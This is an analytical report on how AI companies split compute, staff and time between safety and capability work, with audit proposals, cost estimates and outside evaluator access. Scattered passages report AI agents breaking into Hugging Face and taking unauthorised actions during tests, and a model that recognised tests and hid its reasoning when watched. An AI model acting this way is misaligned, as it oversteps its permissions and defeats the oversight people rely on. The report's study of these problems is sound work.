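| OpenAI's monitoring, 20% | Compute for the work it covers | 2% | It covers a tenth of R&D |
| Anthropic's 2025 classifiers, 23.7% | Compute for running the model | 9.5% | They screen all customer traffic |
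| Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, 1% | Compute for running the model | 0.4% | They screen all customer traffic |

The table can't show which company does more for safety. Anthropic's 6% leaves out compute for serving customers, so it probably leaves out the customer classifiers too. OpenAI's 5 to 10% may already include the new monitoring. If the monitor covered between a quarter and half of OpenAI's compute, its 20% overhead could account for the whole 5 to 10% shift.

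Deciding what counts as safety is a harder problem. Fixing a reward that a model has learned to exploit makes the model both more honest and better at the task. A company can use tests of hacking ability to detect danger and also to check whether training is working.

Suppose 4% of a company's R&D compute goes to projects that help only safety and another 8% to projects that help safety and capability equally. Under Anthropic's rule, which leaves out the mixed projects, the company's safety share is 4%. The share would be 8% if the company counted half of the mixed projects' compute as safety, and 12% if it counted all of it. The company could therefore truthfully report any share from 4% to 12%.

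One week may also be a poor sample of a year. A full assessment of ten evaluations, each the size of the earlier example, uses about 0.4% of the compute for a pre-training run. If pre-training lasts 100 days and the company does the whole assessment in one week, the assessment uses nearly 6% as much compute as a week of pre-training. A sample taken just before a release could therefore differ greatly from one taken a month later.

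Safety's share of compute can also rise when the amount of safety work stays the same. If a company that gives 6% of its R&D compute to safety pauses training that uses another 30% and leaves those chips idle, safety's share of the compute still in use rises to 8.6%. A company that paused its largest runs, as OpenAI did in August, would look more committed to safety by this measure during the pause.

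A more useful disclosure would cover a full year, give GPU-hours as well as percentages, and list mixed projects separately. Readers could then apply their own definition of safety and see whether a falling share meant less safety work or faster growth in other uses of compute.

### Proposals for a minimum share

The best-known proposal comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted this spending to be comparable to spending on capabilities, and cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications were about safety.

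Anthropic's 6% doesn't show how close the company is to that target. A budget includes salaries, and a larger share of salaries than of chips may go to safety. "Ethical use" also covers more than alignment, interpretability and evaluation. If the target applied to compute alone, Anthropic would have needed to spend about $2 billion on safety in the first half of 2026, compared with the roughly $360 million that 6% implies.

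A minimum share of compute could also favour the wrong research. A safety team with too few good experiments could meet the target by running larger models or repeating tests more often than necessary. A company could also meet it without doing any new work, by reclassifying mixed projects as safety research. A minimum share can't work unless someone checks what the company counts as safety research. Whether more compute would lead to more useful safety research is a separate question.

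### Logging and auditing every workload

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes a way to do that checking. Dean and Larsen both work with the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. They want to verify a slowdown, so they focus on how much compute goes to making models more capable.

The proposal caps capability research more than it sets a minimum for safety research. In its illustrative example, capability research takes 66% of a company's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. Most of the freed compute goes to customers, whose share rises to 51%. A company could therefore comply fully while adding very little safety research.

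Under the proposal, companies would first log every job that uses their chips. An entry for a research job would include its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and the job or AI agent that started it. For a customer's request, the company would record the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the text is later used for training. It would also keep the transcript, unless it had agreed not to store that customer's data.

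The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and estimate how much capacity stood idle. AI classifiers and people would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule, under which a project that mainly serves safety can apparently count as safety even if it also improves capabilities.

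In their example of a company without a slowdown, 64% of compute goes to capability research and 4% to other research. Other research is therefore about 6% of all R&D compute, close to Anthropic's figure, though the example isn't based on a measurement of any company. Another 4% of total compute goes to safeguard classifiers, about a fifth of what the company uses to serve customers. That share is much closer to the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 than in 2026.

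Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, its method and an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would verify them. It would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not counted as capability work, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a fraction m of that compute was really capability work, the chance that at least one misclassified project appears in the sample is:

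1 − (1 − m)^30

For m = 10%, the chance is 96%. For m = 2%, it is only 45%, but a company that published a new sample every two weeks would struggle to hide even that much for long. This assumes that a reader would recognise a misclassified project from its description, which a company could make difficult with vague wording.

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under considerable pressure. If that means six percentage points of all compute, it is precise enough to confirm a cut in capability research from 66% to 20%, but not to confirm a small safety share, since the entire 4% for other research in their example is smaller than the possible error.

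Any auditor would find it hard to detect some forms of cheating. Executives could lie, or employees could hide capability work from executives. Dean and Larsen worry more that companies could misclassify capability work or move it to chips outside their records, neither of which requires an outright lie. Plenty of outside capacity is available. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

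To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's Senate Bill 53 requires, and later move them to financial filings or another channel with serious penalties. A chief executive who could be liable for a false figure would have a reason to ask the company's own staff to check it first.

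## Whether compute, staff or time holds back safety work in the laboratories

A resource is the binding constraint on safety work if a little more of it would produce more safety work and a little more of the others would not. A team is short of staff if its chips sit idle until someone designs the next experiment, short of compute if finished designs wait in a queue for chips, and short of time if it has enough of both but cannot finish before the model's release. The binding constraint can differ between two teams in the same laboratory, and it can change within a month.

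Outsiders can't apply the test directly, because companies don't publish their queues or idle hours. The best substitute is to look at what OpenAI and Anthropic chose to add to their safety work when both slowed their training in 2026.

### Compute that a company can afford but uses elsewhere

A company can be short of compute because it can't pay for more or because it uses its chips for other work. Anthropic could clearly pay for more. At the 6% share it measured in July, safety work would have used about $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an analysis of the company's stock-market filing, puts its cash at $131 billion, so doubling safety compute for half a year would have taken about 0.3% of that. The November stock offering raised another $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over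 safety concerns*), though some of it may have gone to existing shareholders, who planned to sell shares alongside the company (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*).

Buying more chips takes time, though. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year contracts signed well before delivery. Tom's Hardware reports that the company buys short-term capacity at a higher price per unit when demand exceeds what it has. So for the next few months, most of the compute for an extra safety experiment has to come from the company's other work.

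The filing calls this compute "a single, fungible pool" (quoted in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). Customers want more of it than there is, so the real cost of a safety experiment is its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of the same chips. In the first half of 2026, each dollar spent on compute to serve customers brought in $6.84 of revenue. Moving $100 million of compute from customers to safety could therefore cost up to $684 million in sales. The loss would be smaller if Anthropic turned away its least profitable customers first.

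Some of the compute pool brings in no direct revenue. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude used up to $640 million of compute in the same six months, nearly twice as much as safety work at the 6% share. Cutting free access by a little over half could have doubled safety compute without turning away paying customers, though free users often become paying ones. Taking the compute from capability research wouldn't reduce sales immediately either, but it would delay the next model.

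The pool is also not fully fungible. Gan notes a warning in the same filing that Anthropic may end up with leased or dedicated equipment poorly suited to its needs. A cluster built for a huge training run may be inefficient for serving customers, and thousands of small safety experiments may not need such a cluster.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ran short of in 2026

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Kahn (2026) mentions the pause together with additional security controls. OpenAI says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. According to 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that gives career advice and publishes on AI risk, OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

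OpenAI must have freed a great deal of compute by pausing its large training runs, but it could have freed compute for tests by shrinking a few training jobs. It had to pause because it couldn't train its strongest models securely enough and needed time to fix that.

A shortage of chips explains Anthropic's pause that summer even less well, because the pause stopped some of the safety tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, after its agents took unauthorised actions in three incidents. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and most reinforcement learning had resumed by September 1. More chips would not have produced more cyber evaluations during those weeks, because Anthropic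 first needed test environments that it could trust to contain the models.

On November 30, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, at least six weeks later. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive outlined laws to slow AI development and described this and other first steps that Anthropic was taking on its own. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal, and had found and fixed more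 than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

Amodei said no incident had prompted Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company may extend the delay if the work isn't good enough by January, and smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

Outsiders cannot check the dates. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that the October filing had already disclosed a delay in pre-training of "more than a month" and listed it among the risks to investors. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since false statements in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The filing said the delay was to protect the model's weights (its parameters) from theft, and the November essay added alignment as a reason. If the filing better reflects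 the original decision, Anthropic delayed mainly because its security was inadequate.

The reported measures add weeks, engineers and secure clusters to safety work. They don't include a larger share of chips for alignment research, although Anthropic may have increased that share without announcing it. If Mark Chen's statement is accurate, OpenAI did shift 5 to 10% of its compute to safety.

### Compute, people or ideas

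The case that compute holds back safety work rests partly on testimony, above all Jan Leike's complaint in 2024 that OpenAI's Superalignment team had struggled to get it. It also rests on how much compute the most demanding work needs. Repeating a reinforcement learning stage fifty times, at a tenth of pre-training compute each time, would cost more than $2 billion for a model with a $500 million final run. That is about six times the value of 6% of Anthropic's research compute over half a year. A safety team that needs to know whether a fix survives full-scale training will use up its compute long before it has tested all its ideas.

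Most rounds aren't like that. At the same 6% share, a week of Anthropic's safety compute could run hundreds of automated searches for fixes on mid-sized models. Leike's complaint also came from one team at one company, more than two years before the events of 2026.

Anthropic's staff moves are the best evidence that laboratories lack people for safety work. Compute was probably not the main problem, because a company can reassign chips in hours, while moving more than 100 engineers is slow and disruptive. Salaries are unlikely to be the obstacle either. If each engineer costs $1 million a year, 100 of them cost about $2 million a week, compared with at least $14 million a week for Anthropic's safety compute. Staff are scarce because few people know how to run frontier training systems, and most of them were busy making models more capable.

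However, the moves may be better evidence about engineering than about research. Some of the engineers will be protecting weights and monitoring agents, which is necessary work but won't produce a new way to tell whether a model is honest. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers of GPT-6 Astra found that about half the time the model could tell it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether it was safe. They needed a better test, because twice as many chips would only have let them run the same tests twice as often on a model that recognised about half of them.

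A central disagreement about Anthropic's plan is how much new ideas matter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's position an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which AI turns out well if everyone does their job properly, and objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If the theory is right, experienced engineers can accomplish a lot in a few careful months. But they can also make training more orderly and secure without solving the main problem, if nobody yet knows how to align a model much smarter than people.

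### Time, and who decides how to use it

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, and that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough unless companies also slowed the improvement of their models to give prevention time to keep up. Some safety work takes a certain number of weeks however much a company spends on it. Engineers from another team need time to learn the new job, and researchers need time to look for slow changes in a model's behaviour. In November, Anthropic chose to delay even though it had money, chips and staff.

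Six weeks is not much time if the hard problems are unsolved. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project), Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will require many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Extra weeks also do little unless people use them differently. Anthropic is using them to make staffing and technical changes, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the time from the effect of the staff.

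Management priorities explain most of the shortages, though they can't be a binding constraint in quite the same sense as compute, staff or time, because priorities are how a company divides those resources. The engineers whom Anthropic moved in 2026 already worked there, and the weeks came out of its own schedule. OpenAI diverted its extra compute from training new models. Executives could have made all of these changes earlier.

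Competition limits what executives are willing to do. 80,000 Hours points out that any company that holds back gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers. It adds that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Firstpost reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safety controls. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, later asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow the whole field, according to Fortune (2026). The executives who signed would have had less reason to do so if they could easily have slowed down on their own.

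Competition still leaves companies some freedom. Mowshowitz read the October filing as showing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, apart from admitting outside evaluators. A month later, Anthropic announced that it was slowing down on its own, at least for six weeks. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, so its directors have more legal room than those of an ordinary company to accept the financial cost of slowing down.

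Evidence from 2026 suggests that the immediate shortages were of secure systems, experienced engineers and time before the next large training run. All three were short largely because companies had put capability work first. Compute seems to have been the tightest constraint only on work that retrains a full-sized model, and perhaps on automated research.

### What six weeks of delay costs

No company has published the cost of a delay, but we can estimate rough limits from the filing. The first is the value of idle chips. Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), or about $430 million a week. A single delayed run would idle only part of that compute. For a run costing $500 million to $1 billion over 100 days, six weeks of idle chips would be worth $210 million to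 $420 million.

Anthropic can't save much of this by leaving the chips idle. About 80% of the compute spending it expected over the next decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to a Reuters report on an earlier draft of the filing, cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). But Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers who are waiting. At the first half's average of $6.84 in revenue per dollar of chips, $210 million of chips could bring in as much as $1.4 billion. That is optimistic, because some chips would be unsuitable and the waiting customers may pay less than the average. Still, a delay in training could raise revenue for a while.

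The larger cost comes later, when the new model reaches the market six weeks late. Revenue grew 45% between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion. If all of that growth depended on new models and every later model also slipped by six weeks, revenue at any given time would be lower by:

1 − 1 ÷ 1.45^(6/13) ≈ 16%

At the third quarter's revenue, that is about $2.6 billion a quarter. Anthropic's first operating profit, in the second quarter, was close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). The estimate is high because much of the growth comes from new customers and additional capacity, not new models. Anthropic also kept selling and updating its existing models during the delay.

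Investors didn't appear to mind the pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, and Tech Trenches puts the rise at about 7%. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. Anthropic was worth around $1.3 trillion, so a loss of $2.6 billion would be 0.2% of its value, too little to show up in a day's trading.

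Losing ground to competitors may matter more. Leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months, according to Mathur's account of Amodei's essay. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. Anthropic had given up some of its lead earlier in the year by holding Mythos back from February to June.

### When compute does the research

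If AI agents can do safety research, a team that is short of researchers can use agents instead, and its work is then limited by compute rather than staff. At the hourly rates in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's experiment, a million dollars buys about 250,000 hours of agents' work or 6,700 hours of people's. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents already do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work.

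People still limit the total if they have to do part of the work. Suppose people must do a fraction h of it, such as choosing the question and checking the result, and agents do the rest k times as fast as people would:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ k)

If people must do a fifth of the work on a project and agents do the rest ten times as fast, the project goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even infinitely fast agents would make it only five times as fast. Past a certain point, another researcher who can judge the results adds more than another thousand agents. If an engineer spent half an hour reviewing each of Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes, the reviews would take 9,000 hours, or about five years of one person's work.

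Checking results probably takes up a larger share of safety research than of capability research, because success in safety research is harder to measure. Automation may therefore help capability research more, which would leave safety further behind even if both received the same number of AI agents.

The same agents can also do capability work, so using them for safety means giving up more capability progress as they improve. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic presents "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage this. Pausing would also set a company back further as agents improve. 80,000 Hours explains that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead, but a competitor whose agents could do all of the research might make several months' worth of progress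 in that time.

For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for capability research, but alignment and security researchers can start using it immediately. If a new frontier model appeared every seven weeks, safety researchers would have the newest one to themselves for nearly 30% of the time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. At the same pace of releases, capability researchers would then always be at least one model behind. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides what counts as capability or safety work, and nobody outside the company can yet check those decisions.

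### Gan's model of who should give up compute

If safety work needs more compute, a laboratory has to take it from customers or from capability research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these two options in a mathematical model from November 2026. The model covers one company during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it surpasses the top human experts. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the company gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers throughout. Total compute doubles every six months.

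Halving the share of compute that goes to capability research lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 22.1. For a given model and amount of total compute, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of that share, so halving it cuts the pace to 71% of its previous level. The delay is smaller than that slowdown alone would produce because total compute keeps growing.

Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that reduces all later danger. The model calculates how fast the stock grows, compared with its growth at the original 5% share, and what it does to the risk:

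learning rate = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

danger per month = (risk from the model's current capability + risk from the gain in capability that month) × e^(−knowledge)

probability of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−total danger)

Half of the learning happens without any compute set aside for safety, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half depends on safety compute and has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Slower capability research gives knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also means more months of exposure to the danger at each level.

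A regulator tries to minimise the risk within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, and no level of capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

Who should give up compute depends on what happens after the takeoff period, when capability research no longer needs its half. If customers can use all the compute this frees, they gain a lot from finishing early, so they lose less by giving up some compute now than by waiting longer. If they can't use it, a delay harms them little, and capability research should give up compute too. This is the case when the customer share after the period is below 63.5%.

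If the extra compute for safety comes from customers' share, more of it should be taken at the beginning, because early safety knowledge reduces the danger in all later periods and compute for customers becomes more valuable as models improve. A fixed split within the same limit would give safety 14.8% of compute and customers 35.2%, while research would keep its 50%. By a rough calculation with the model's formulas, that split would reduce a 75% risk to about 58%. Moving the safety work towards the start reduces it to 51%, or reduces an initial risk of 25% to 14%. In both cases, the total danger falls by roughly half. Allowing cuts in capability research as well would lower either risk by less than one additional percentage point.

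Gan acknowledges that none of these risks is estimated from data. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the 25% is a lower-risk case. Gan also chose the value of safety research to match a judgement in the same example, so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. This is optimistic about what a year of research can do, and the result depends heavily on it. If safety research were half as productive, the same policy would cut the risk from 75% only to about 63%.

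Other assumptions in the model also favor its result. The value of services to customers rises with the square root of their compute, so cutting that compute by more than a fifth lowers their value by only 11.5%. The model also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that all danger ends with the takeoff period. It includes no rival company and uses a 12-month limit to represent competition.

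Gan's advice to take compute from customers rather than from capability research may not hold for a real company. The advice reverses if capability research uses more than about 64% of compute, and Gan argues that Anthropic is past that point because at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than paying customers. But that 73% includes safety research and free users. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's highest estimate for free users, and then 6% of the remainder for safety, leaves about 62% for capability research. If free users cost almost nothing, the figure is about 69%. Anthropic is too close to the 64% threshold for the model to show whether customers or capability research should give up compute.

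The model also has no variable for staff. It assumes that extra compute always produces more safety knowledge, which is the point in dispute. A company that tripled the compute for safety research but had too few people to design experiments and check the results would gain less than Gan calculates.

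## Compute and access outside the laboratories

Anthropic's safety work uses at least $14 million of compute a week, based on the 6% share the company measured in July 2026. Outside the large companies, that would be a big budget for a whole year. The nonprofit evaluator METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which would pay for about five weeks of compute at that rate if METR spent nothing on salaries. ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* mentions a figure of $10 million for CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, which would pay for less than a week if that is the centre's budget.

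Some kinds of research need only a small budget. For a few dollars, a team can fine-tune an open-weight model to make it safer. Repeated agentic tests and pre-training experiments can use up a whole grant, and testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, whatever the team's budget.

### What $100,000 of compute buys

Universities fell behind industry before chatbots became popular. In 2021, industry's models were 29 times as large as academic ones, according to a *Science* study cited in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. The share of new AI PhDs going to industry also rose, from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020.

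Public grants are small by industry standards. The US National Science Foundation's AI safety programme, a partnership with the private funder Open Philanthropy, amounts to $10.9 million, according to the Substack post *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. That is about 2% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4, and such grants usually have to pay for salaries as well as chips.

A university team with $100,000 to spend on compute could rent 40,000 H100-hours at $2.50 per hour, the rate used in the EvalEval account. The table compares that budget with work described in earlier sections, assuming all chips of this class cost the same.

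| Work | Approximate cost | What $100,000 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 safety examples | $5 | 20,000 runs |
| Automated search for a fix to one fault in a small model, about 150 rounds | $1,150 | 87 searches |
| PaperBench, one agent, one run | $9,500 | 10 runs |
| Week-long automated search on a mid-sized model | $40,000 | 2 searches |
| Pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens | $50,000 | 2 runs |
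| Last three weeks of Olmo's reinforcement learning | $280,000 | about a third of a run |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard, nine models, eight runs each | $320,000 | less than a third |
| Pre-training Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model | $2.6 million | 4% of a run |

No team could analyze 20,000 tuning runs, so compute doesn't limit this kind of work. Much interpretability research isn't limited by compute either, because it seldom needs a frontier model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also inspect all its internals, which companies rarely let outsiders do with closed models.

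Testing a model can cost a university more than training it. A team that can afford to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model may not be able to afford the benchmarks that reviewers take seriously. Running six agents through PaperBench three times each would cost more than $150,000 at o1's prices, though newer agents cost much less to run. Even the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had stopped evaluating new models by April 2026 so that its team could work on reliability.

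Pre-training experiments are out of reach for a different reason. A single run provides only weak evidence, so each experiment needs several. Tice and colleagues could afford only one run of each of their four models. Three runs of each would cost $600,000 at the university team's rate.

A public supercomputer can close that gap. A machine with 5,000 chips of this class, about the size of Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, supplies 120,000 GPU-hours a day with all of them running. It would take two days to complete the twelve runs, about nine days to pre-train Olmo, and more than five years to train Grok 4.

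Publicly provided chips don't help outsiders test a closed model, because the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers. Outsiders have to send requests to the company, which runs the model on its own chips, so they need tokens and the company's permission.

### Days to test and a shared connection

Some testers now get only days with a model before release, where they used to get weeks, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers. The company limits how many requests the connection will accept, so they soon reach the cap. The time needed for an evaluation is then:

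days = tokens × number of testers ÷ (tokens allowed per minute × 1,440)

If four testers equally share a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, each would need about 28 days of continuous running to complete the 200-task evaluation from the earlier example, which uses 20 billion tokens. A tester with only one week would finish about a quarter of it, even with a larger grant. The wait would be shorter if the company didn't count repeated text towards the limit.

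Axios also reported that larger tests were making good security benchmarks prohibitively expensive, but compute is only part of that expense. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, received a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that building the test responsibly would require buying information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt at one of its cyber tasks, so buying the flaws could cost far more than running the models.

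Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributes the short windows and limited connections to the fact that companies give access voluntarily. As a result, he told Axios, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who complains too much about a three-day window may be refused access next time.

More time and tokens wouldn't solve every problem either, because models increasingly cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative about untested settings.

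### Three kinds of access

A tester may have plenty of one kind of access to a model and none of another. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have, and combines these into three access levels.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | Time |
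|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers and reasoning, including from earlier checkpoints and a version without safety training | The system prompt, the topics left out of training, the company's safeguards and brief statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it on their own data and see the probability of each token | Also how the company ran its tests and set up the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
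| AL3 | Also read and change its internal states, and train it towards goals they choose | Also the full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The 20-day figure comes from the EU's Code of Practice, under which 20 days is enough for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 included AISI, so a government institute got no more time than a nonprofit. Both cases fell short of the lowest level on time alone.

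With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build a suitable scaffold or rerun what failed. They can run their existing tests, which find the obvious problems. The paper bases its argument on these practical steps and doesn't compare a short and a long test of the same model, so it doesn't show how many dangers a one-week test misses. The experiments on token budgets and scaffolds described earlier suggest that the number isn't small. But during a longer window the developer may keep changing the model, so customers may get a different version from the one evaluators tested.

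Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of compute. A tester who sees only a model's text may need thousands of attempts to catch a rare harmful answer. A tester who can also see token probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is by having the model process it once. This works for a short answer that the tester has thought of in advance, but not for a 200-step cyberattack, which a model could carry out in countless ways.

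Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide AL2 now with little security risk. Companies have already offered most of its parts separately, including fine-tuning and token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, with details of the design and known weaknesses. AL3 is harder to provide securely, because someone who can read a model's internal states may be able to reconstruct parts of the model. At the time of the paper, no outside evaluator had tried this access on a closed model.

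Information is the kind of access that takes the least compute to provide. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, the company supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Sharing such information takes staff time and exposes secrets, but it uses almost no compute.

### Free tokens and shared results

Developers can spare outside evaluators the cost of tokens by providing them for free. METR is funded by donations, but it has also received access and tokens from AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, early support of this kind came with informal pilot projects, and METR wanted formal arrangements instead.

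Such gifts cost the giver less than customers would pay for the same tokens. At Anthropic's ratio of revenue to serving costs in the first half of 2026, a $1 million gift at customer prices uses about $150,000 of compute, though it costs more if it displaces paying customers.

METR could probably do without the free tokens. At $112,000 a round, the higher of the earlier estimates, ten rounds of the 200-task evaluation would cost only 1.6% of the $71 million. A university team with $100,000 couldn't pay for one round at that price, so free tokens matter much more to academics than to the evaluators who usually get them.

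Evaluators can also avoid paying for the same test twice by sharing their results. The EvalEval Coalition's project Every Eval Ever provides a common format for test results. Its software converts logs from several widely used evaluation tools into that format, and dozens of contributors have deposited results in a public repository. A team that finds a full record of a $9,500 PaperBench run there can spend its money on a variation instead of repeating the run.

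Using each expensive test result twice would halve its cost per use. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* predicts that this would save more than every method of shortening tests combined, which is doubtful because Ndzomga's shorter agentic tests saved between 44 and 70%. But a team can do both, and sharing results has the advantage of not leaving out the hardest tasks. Neither method helps much in the week before a release, because nobody outside the company has run the new model yet.

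### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator working inside the company can avoid the shared connection and see far more than the model's answers. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Its six members have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's findings on risks and incidents. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing what they cover.

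Other evaluators get less access than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier in which evaluators could publish without approval but would see less than METR does.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements with four organisations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that a team of six from Apollo Research will use compute provided by OpenAI to examine, over four months, whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to checkpoints and monitoring records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, another nonprofit, will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and that Goodfire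 will analyse models' internals during training.

This arrangement partly meets a demand from Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote on X in July that release was no longer the important barrier. A capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests, as OpenAI's agents had just done at Hugging Face. An outsider who gets the finished model a week before launch gets it too late to prevent such harm.

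Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise of employee-level access. Each organisation instead gets the access its own project needs. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Restrictions on conversations matter because employees often know where the problems are. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

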